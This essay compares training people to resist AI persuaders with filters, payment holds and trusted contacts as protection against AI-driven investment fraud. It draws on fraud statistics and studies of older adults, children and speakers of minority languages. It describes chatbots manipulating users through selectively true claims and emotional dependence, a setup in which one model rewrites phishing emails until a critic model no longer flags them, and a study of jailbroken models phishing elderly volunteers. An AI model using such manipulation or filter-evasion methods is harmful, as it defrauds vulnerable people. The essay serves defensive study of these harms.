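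The premise that human resistance hardly improves also leaves out what people can do with tools. If the teacher learns to ask a separate assistant for the best argument against an offer, she should get better answers as language models improve. The skill would then keep some of its value against better persuaders, but only while she has an assistant she can trust.

### Refusing without winning the argument

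Supporters of boosting can accept that AI will always argue better than the teacher, because she doesn't have to win the argument to refuse. She can say no without giving a reason, wait until Monday, or look up the firm.

Checking can also be much easier than persuading. The teacher needs only one decisive fact to reject the fund, such as its absence from the official register, which the chatbot can't change however persuasive it becomes. If the chatbot made 37 claims and each took two minutes to check, she wouldn't need to spend 74 minutes checking them all.

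Suppose b is the share of people whom a fraudulent chatbot convinces, and k is the share of those people who check the register before paying, and stop when they find nothing. The share who lose money is

b(1 − k)

If a persuader convinces 40% of people and 90% of them check, 4% lose money. A better persuader that convinces 80% would double this to 8%, which is still fairly low. But if it also talked people out of checking, so that only half did, 40% would lose money. A rule to always check therefore protects people well against a persuader that only makes the offer sound better, but much less against one that can convince them that today is an exception. The policy experiments didn't measure how good AI is at persuading people to make such exceptions.

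This reply also works better for fraud than for politics. If a chatbot urges the teacher to support a change in immigration policy, she can't check a register to find out whether she should, and there may be no single decision that she could delay.

### Whether persuasion will level off

AI persuasion might level off before it becomes overwhelming. The 2025 study mentions communication theories that predict hard psychological limits on how far people can be persuaded. Bengio and colleagues add that persuasion may be harder outside the laboratory, because people there have more to lose by changing their minds and hear competing views. Delivering a message to people also often costs more than generating it.

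But persuasion could level off at a point that is already harmful. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025 that combining the most persuasive options they tested would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5 points. A scammer can also profit from a tiny success rate. If one person in 1,000 pays now, persuading one more in every 1,000 would double his income.

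The effects also fade. When the researchers contacted participants from the 2026 policy experiments again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. Fading matters for political opinions, but the teacher can transfer $20,000 in a minute, before the effect fades, and regret it for years. In the 2025 study, about 40% of the effect remained after a month, so she can't count on it wearing off if she waits a day.

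### Selective truths and long relationships

Checking protects the teacher less if everything the chatbot says is true. Suppose the fund is legal and registered but a poor investment. The chatbot says that it gained 14% last year, which she can confirm. It doesn't mention that the fund lost 30% the year before, so someone who invested two years ago has lost about 20%. The firm still passes the check that her rule requires.

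AI seems able to persuade people without making false claims. In the 2025 study, telling a model to use made-up information led to more false claims but didn't make it significantly more persuasive. The most persuasive models and prompts tended to be less accurate. For example, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate when it was told to rely on facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. But persuasion depended on the total number of claims, and there was no sign that false ones worked better. A persuader that replaced its false claims with carefully selected true ones might therefore be almost as persuasive.

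A long relationship creates a different problem, because the user may become attached to the chatbot. The participants in the policy experiments were talking to strangers, whereas the teacher has had two weeks to grow fond of her chatbot. Bengio and colleagues report that AI companion apps have attracted tens of millions of users, some of whom have become strongly emotionally dependent. A dependent user may find it painful to refuse the chatbot, and if she waits a day before deciding, she may spend that day talking to it.

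Repeated conversations could also keep an effect from fading. Suppose each conversation moves her e points, and a share r of the accumulated effect remains by the next one. If the effects simply add up, her total shift just after a conversation approaches

e / (1 − r)

With an effect of 13 points per conversation, 40% of which remains after a month, monthly conversations would build up to about 22 points. If the effect faded at the same rate between weekly conversations, they would build up to about 68 points. That is probably far too high, because later conversations are likely to add less. Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers still need to test whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects.

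### Why filters face the same race

As AI persuaders improve, filtering also gets harder. Czybik and colleagues describe a system by Qi and colleagues in which one language model writes phishing emails and another criticizes them until they no longer look suspicious. Scammers can use the same method to adapt to a filter. Filters still have an advantage over training people, because a provider can update a filter for every customer overnight.

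Language models can already be good detectors. In the study with 101 participants, Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 381 emails with 97.25% accuracy and no false alarms. But even if all 381 had been legitimate, that result would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.8%. At that rate, if only one message in 100 is manipulative, almost half of the messages the filter removes could be legitimate.

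True statements are harder to filter than phishing. In the 2025 study, 81% of the AI's claims were accurate, so a filter that deleted every false claim would remove only 19% of the total. An honest adviser might also mention last year's 14% gain. To deal with the selective use of true statements, a filter has to look beyond individual statements, which it can do in at least three ways.

A filter can restore what the persuader left out. When the chatbot mentions the 14% gain, the filter could add the earlier loss, the fees and the operator's commission. The DISARM experiment supports revealing a hidden incentive. The filter would have to identify what matters to the teacher's decision and find facts that the seller would rather she didn't see. This is feasible for investments, where there are standard questions to ask. In politics, people disagree about which missing facts matter, so a filter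 that supplies them may become another persuader.

A filter can also slow the persuader down. In the 2026 experiments, limiting the AI to roughly human speed and message length reduced its effect by about 30%. A filter could show the teacher the first 50 words of each message, hold back the rest until she asks for it, and leave a minute and a half between messages. It could do this without judging whether the messages were true. However, the AI in the experiments wrote short messages, which is different from having long ones cut up, and this filter would also make an honest chatbot less informative.

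Finally, it can hold the payment whatever the chatbot says, but when the hold ends, she still has to decide whether a legal fund is a good investment.

### The measurement that would settle it

To find out whether boosting must fall behind AI persuaders as they improve, researchers would have to compare trained and untrained people against persuaders of increasing ability. They could train a random half of the participants, wait a month, and then randomly assign everyone to an older or a newer model. All the models would have the same goal and the same amount of time, and participants could look things up. The table shows two invented outcomes.

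| Persuader | Untrained people who follow bad advice | Trained people, if training keeps up | Trained people, if training loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Current model | 50% | 25% | 40% |
| Future model | 60% | 30% | 58% |

If training keeps up with AI persuaders, it halves the number of people who follow bad advice, whichever model they face. If it falls behind, its benefit shrinks from 20 percentage points to 10 and then to 2 as models become more persuasive. Even if training keeps up, trained people do worse against better persuaders, so they may still need other protection.

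Some of the persuaders should be truthful. In one version of their experiments, Akbulut and colleagues gave a model a covert goal but told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation. Researchers could use similar instructions here. Some participants should also talk to an honest adviser with good advice, to check that training hasn't just made people distrustful. A version lasting several weeks would show whether the training still works over a long relationship.

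The researchers would need about 700 people in each of four groups (trained and untrained, with the older and the current model) to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the benefit of training from 20 points to 10. They would have to repeat the trial with newly trained people as new models appeared. They should also add groups that use a filter, because the argument against boosting supports filtering only if filters lose effectiveness more slowly than trained people do.

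## Who is protected and who is left exposed

Even if training keeps up with AI persuaders on average, it may help only people who were already fairly hard to fool. Suppose a scam targets two groups of 100 people, and without help 20 people in the first group and 40 in the second would fall for it. A course that helps only the first group, halving its victims, cuts the total from 60 to 50 but widens the gap between the groups from 20 to 30. A filter in the telephone network that stops 80% of scam calls for everyone leaves 4 victims in the first group and 8 in the second. If only the first group can afford the filter, it has 4 victims and the second group still has 40.

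Each design therefore narrows or widens inequality depending on what it demands of the user.

| Design | What the user needs | Who may go without |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on a phone or computer | A recent device, sometimes a subscription, a language the software handles well, and trust in the provider | People with an old phone or only a landline |
| Filter in the telephone network or at the bank | An account with a company that runs one | People whose company doesn't bother |
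| Training | Time, motivation, literacy, and memory for the lesson | People who work long hours, read poorly or forget |
| Questions or forced pauses | Working memory and patience | People who are tired, confused or dislike the effort |

### Older adults

Fraud losses reported by Americans aged 60 and over rose from about $600 million in 2020 to just over $3 billion in 2025, according to Rijo (2026), in *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress*. The figures come from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. They don't show how much AI contributed to the rise, according to IBTimes UK's *Older Americans Report $3B Lost to Fraud in 2025*.

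Older people may lose more money to scams without being easier to deceive. The FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025) shows that in 2024, adjusted for population size, people aged 60 and over were less likely than younger adults to report losing money and much more likely to report a scam they had avoided. They may be better at avoiding losses, or just more willing to report failed attempts. National Law Review's *FTC and DOJ Report on Older-Adult Consumer Fraud* describes the same pattern in 2025, but people aged 80 and over who lost money reported a median loss of $2,000.

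The median reported loss for people aged 60 and over was about $900, according to Money Talks News' *Scam Losses Topped $3 Billion for Americans 60 and Older*. The average was about $24,000 because 6% of the loss reports accounted for 70% of the money.

FBI figures on internet crime show a similar pattern. HousingWire reports that people aged 60 and over filed 201,266 complaints in 2025, reporting losses of $7.75 billion. People in their 30s and 40s filed more complaints but lost less in total, according to Fox News. The FBI and FTC figures overlap, so adding them together would double-count some losses.

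In a survey by AARP, an advocacy group for older Americans, 41% of people aged 50 and over said they had been victims of fraud, compared with 35% of younger adults. If people were counting fraud from any point in their lives, the older group had more years to become victims.

All these comparisons are uncertain because most victims never report fraud, and only about 46% of the FTC's fraud reports for 2025 included the person's age. The FTC estimates that fraud, including unreported cases, cost older adults between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion that year.

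Age didn't predict phishing clicks in a simple way either. In the 15-month trial with 14,733 employees, 18- and 19-year-olds were the most likely to click, and people in their 50s clicked more than those in their 20s or over 60. Employees who mainly used one specialized program, such as shop workers, clicked more than people who used computers all day and people who rarely used them. But people still working after 60 may be healthier than others their age, so these results may not apply to the retired teacher.

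In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers. Twelve (11%, 95% confidence interval roughly 6% to 18%) clicked on at least one link. The study had no younger comparison group and no human-written emails, so it can't show that older people are especially vulnerable or that AI made the emails more effective. The volunteers also knew they were in a study about email, which may have made them more careful.

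One of the people who clicked, a retired physician aged 85, said he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank had declined the transaction. A filter on his messages might also have helped, but only if it covered the channel the scammer used. In 2024, people aged 80 and over reported far higher losses from scams that began with a phone call than from scams that began any other way.

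### Who learns from fraud education

Some of the best evidence on fraud education comes from *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?* (Burke, Kieffer and colleagues, 2021), a randomized trial of 1,976 US adults of all ages. One group watched a three-minute video about the tactics behind investment fraud, another read the same information as text, and a third received no lesson. Participants then rated, from 1 to 10, how likely they would be to invest in fraudulent and legitimate offers. Three months later, half of the people who had received a lesson got it again in the other format as a reminder.

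| Offers | No lesson | Text only | Video only | Lesson and reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent, immediately | 5.4 | 3.0 | 3.2 | – |
| Legitimate, immediately | 5.1 | 4.5 | 4.8 | – |
| Fraudulent, after six months | 5.8 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

The lessons immediately made people much less interested in the fraudulent offers and slightly less interested in the legitimate one. After six months, a single lesson no longer had a detectable effect. People who had received a reminder still rated the fraudulent offers about 0.55 points lower than people with no lesson did, which was roughly a quarter of the original effect. They were no more wary of legitimate offers.

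Burke and colleagues conclude that reminders make the benefit last. However, no participant received their only lesson at three months, so a single recent lesson might have worked just as well.

Almost all the benefit of the reminder went to people in the top two-thirds for cognitive ability or financial literacy, with no clear effect in the bottom third. Text alone even seemed to backfire for people in the bottom third for cognitive ability. After six months, their estimate of the chance of losing money on fraudulent offers was 5.9 percentage points lower than that of similar people who had received no lesson. Only about 100 people in that third got just the text, so this could be a chance result, but it is a good reason to test lessons on people who find reading difficult.

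Supporters of education can reply that people with more financial knowledge are more likely to invest, so scammers may target them more. Training them could prevent large losses even if it widened the gap in skill. The participants weren't risking their own money, so the trial doesn't show how much loss the training would have prevented.

Another trial studied older people who had already paid a mail scammer. Researchers working with the US Postal Inspection Service randomly assigned addresses to receive one letter, the letter and five further mailings two weeks apart, or nothing. The letter told people that they had paid a scammer, that others might target them, and how to spot mail scams. *A Fraud Awareness Mail Campaign* reports a significant reduction in repeat victimization.

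This approach reaches people without a smartphone when they have a reason to pay attention. It also reaches a group at high risk. A briefing from NAPSA (2025), an association of adult protective services workers, on the trial cites an estimate that the chance of becoming a victim again rises with age.

Burke and colleagues also describe an experiment by Scheibe and colleagues in which callers warned past fraud victims about particular scams. Two to four weeks later, these people were better at resisting telemarketing schemes, especially the one the caller had warned them about. Someone warned about fake lotteries might therefore still be vulnerable to the investment chatbot.

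### Designs that reward effort

In the meal experiment, cognitive forcing was more helpful to people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a study in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients might become violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, most clearly among people with a low need for cognition.

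Those people may be able to think well but want to finish, as most people do when an assistant interrupts them. But if a bank made every customer write a paragraph before a transfer, the customers who would have thought about it anyway could gain the most.

Designers might narrow this gap by making checks easier. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance on AI only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone. For the teacher, a button that looks up the fund in the official register may be more useful than being asked how she could confirm that the fund exists. She would be more likely to check, though she would get less practice.

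In a brain-imaging study they cite, people tended to disregard warnings that interrupted another task, but did so much less when the warning came at a quieter moment. A designer could therefore show the warning after the teacher finishes typing and before the payment goes through, which might especially help someone who finds it hard to keep two things in mind.

### People with cognitive impairment

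Training is probably least suitable for people who have trouble learning or remembering what it teaches. *The Causes and Consequences of Financial Fraud Among Older Americans* reports that declining cognition predicts fraud victimization. Overconfidence in one's financial knowledge is also associated with victimization, so some people who need help may see no reason to take a course or install a filter.

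The results from Burke and colleagues suggest caution about training, but their bottom third were people with relatively low test scores, not dementia. Someone with mild impairment might still follow a fixed rule, such as hanging up and calling her daughter, if it is written on a card beside the telephone.

A filter or payment hold depends less on her memory. But if she forgets why her bank stopped the payment, a scammer on the phone can give her his own explanation and tell her how to get the payment through, so the bank may need to speak to someone else as well.

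A diagnosis of cognitive impairment isn't a good way to decide who needs protection. McKnight's Senior Living describes an experiment in which researchers at Rush University Medical Center imitated a real imposter scam. Many older adults were vulnerable, including people without cognitive impairment.

The fading rule described earlier is an alternative, because it also works in reverse. If the teacher began to fail tests she used to pass, her assistant would gradually restore its warnings without anyone having to diagnose her. But her falling scores would amount to sensitive medical information.

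### Children and adolescents

Parents already make many decisions for young children, so a filter for an eight-year-old raises fewer objections than one for an adult. It becomes harder to justify as the child grows up. If the filter is still making every decision when she is 17, she will have had little practice at deciding for herself by the time she can switch it off and open a bank account.

The 18- and 19-year-olds who clicked most in the workplace trial may have lacked experience, although the trial can't show whether earlier practice would have helped them.

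Schools can teach children whose parents would never buy a protective assistant. The lateral reading lessons in high school government classes worked across a school district, which is encouraging, but they taught students to judge websites, not to resist a chatbot that acts like a friend. In the mathematics experiment, high school students who practiced with GPT-4 later did worse without it, which is a reason not to give teenagers an assistant that only gives verdicts.

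A sensible arrangement would strictly filter a young child's contacts and payments, then let her make more of these decisions herself as she passes tests without the assistant's help. Richer families could still buy better tools, so schools would have to provide both the assistant and the lessons to avoid widening the gap.

### Schooling and language

People with little schooling may find written warnings difficult even when they are good at judging character. Burke and colleagues found no sign that the effect of the video alone depended on cognitive ability or financial literacy. Its benefit had disappeared for everyone after six months, but spoken lessons with regular reminders would be worth testing.

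Heiding and Lermen argue that language models let scammers translate their messages fluently and adapt them to other cultures. Speakers of minority languages may once have been protected because few foreign criminals could write to them convincingly. They may lose that protection before anyone builds a good scam filter for their language.

Suppose a filter catches 95 of 100 scam messages in English but only 70 of 100 in another language. A speaker of that language then receives 30 scam messages where an English speaker receives 5, yet both phones show the same reassuring icon. The filter could also raise more false alarms in that language if it misclassifies ordinary expressions as pressure. Providers should publish hit and false-alarm rates for each language they claim to support.

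Training has to be available in a language people understand. The FTC's email alerts, which go to more than 438,000 subscribers, come in English and Spanish. People also find it harder to look up a firm if the register and the news about it are in a language they can't read. Checks that don't depend on wording, such as confirming that a call comes from a relative's phone, should work equally well for everyone with a suitable device.

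### Filtering for the vulnerable and boosting everyone else

These differences suggest a compromise in which vulnerable people get filters and everyone else gets boosts. People who can't easily learn would be protected without having to, while others would keep their skills and avoid a filter's false alarms. This follows Hertwig's advice to prefer a nudge when people lack the ability or motivation for a boost.

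It is hard to decide who is vulnerable. Suppose a bank has 200 customers over 70 and 800 younger ones, and that 30 of the older customers and 40 of the younger ones would fall for a scam. If the bank filters messages for everyone over 70, it protects 30 of the 70 people who need help, misses the other 40, and screens the messages of 170 people who could have managed alone.

Testing individuals would be more accurate than going by age, but an annual assessment would miss changes in capacity during the year. The teacher might pass easily on a Monday morning but fail on a Thursday afternoon after two weeks of flattery. Someone recently widowed might need help for six months and then no longer need it.

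Stigma is another problem, because people may refuse a product if using it means admitting they can't look after themselves. The FTC's Pass It On campaign tries to avoid this by treating older people as experienced advisers who can share information about scams with friends and family. The agency has distributed more than 23.5 million items since 2014, which shows organizations want the material but not that it prevents fraud.

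The most serious objection is that someone else may decide for a competent adult. If the teacher makes one bad investment, her daughter might take control of the filter and block charity appeals or messages from a man the daughter dislikes. Some relatives would mainly be protecting their inheritance, and a few would be stealing the money themselves. This is more paternalistic than a default setting because the teacher may not be able to reverse it. She should choose in advance who can change the settings, for how long, and how she can challenge a decision.

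### Sorting payments instead of people

A bank can avoid some of these problems by applying stronger protection to risky payments, whoever makes them. In the FTC's 2024 data for all ages, 13% of people who reported a loss had lost $10,000 or more, and their losses made up 93% of the money lost. If the bank held every customer's large payments to new recipients for a day, it wouldn't have to label anyone as vulnerable.

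Some of that money would still have been lost, because many victims make several smaller payments and some would confirm the transfer the next day. Honest customers buying a house would also have to plan ahead.

A fixed threshold also favors people with savings. Losing $300 could be worse for someone with $400 in her account than losing $10,000 for someone with a million. The bank could instead hold any payment to a new recipient if it exceeds a fifth of the customer's balance, and offer a quick way to release urgent payments such as rent.

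In June 2026 the US House of Representatives passed the Financial Exploitation Prevention Act by 414 votes to 2, according to UA.News' *Americans aged 60+ report losing $3 billion to fraud*. The bill would let certain financial institutions temporarily delay a transaction if they reasonably suspect that someone is exploiting the customer. This is more selective than delaying all large payments, but staff might be quicker to suspect exploitation when the customer is 80 than when a 40-year-old makes the same transfer.

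### Trusted contacts

US brokerage firms ask customers to name a trusted contact, someone the firm can call if it suspects exploitation. This arrangement can leave the decision with the customer. If the teacher tries to send $20,000 to the fund, her broker could call her daughter, who could talk to her mother but would have no power to stop the payment.

*Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* (LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues, 2025) describes focus groups with 37 people aged 65 and over, who often depended on trusted relationships to detect scams. The researchers suggest making young people active partners in protecting older relatives. Focus groups can show what people do and want, but not whether this support reduces their losses.

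Some evidence suggests that an outsider can recognize a scam before the victim does. National Law Review reports that in the year to June 2026, the FBI notified 10,143 victims of investment scams, 77% of whom hadn't known the investment was fraudulent. The FBI's intervention prevented an estimated $646 million in losses, or about $64,000 per person. That estimate depends on how much people would otherwise have lost, which nobody can observe. FBI agents also have more information and authority than most relatives.

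Scammers try to prevent such conversations by telling victims not to speak to friends or family and coaching them on what to say to bank staff. They can also use AI to imitate a grandchild's voice, so the firm needs to call a number it already has on file.

Relatives often get involved too late. In 2024, someone else filed about 16% of the FTC's reports for people aged 80 and over, and the median loss in those cases was $6,000. A trusted contact could help earlier, but only if the person has somebody they trust. *Spot the Scam* (2026), a study of scam emails in younger and older adults, examines whether loneliness may make people more susceptible. If it does, a system that relies on relatives will leave out some of those who need it most, unless a bank or charity offers them someone else to call.
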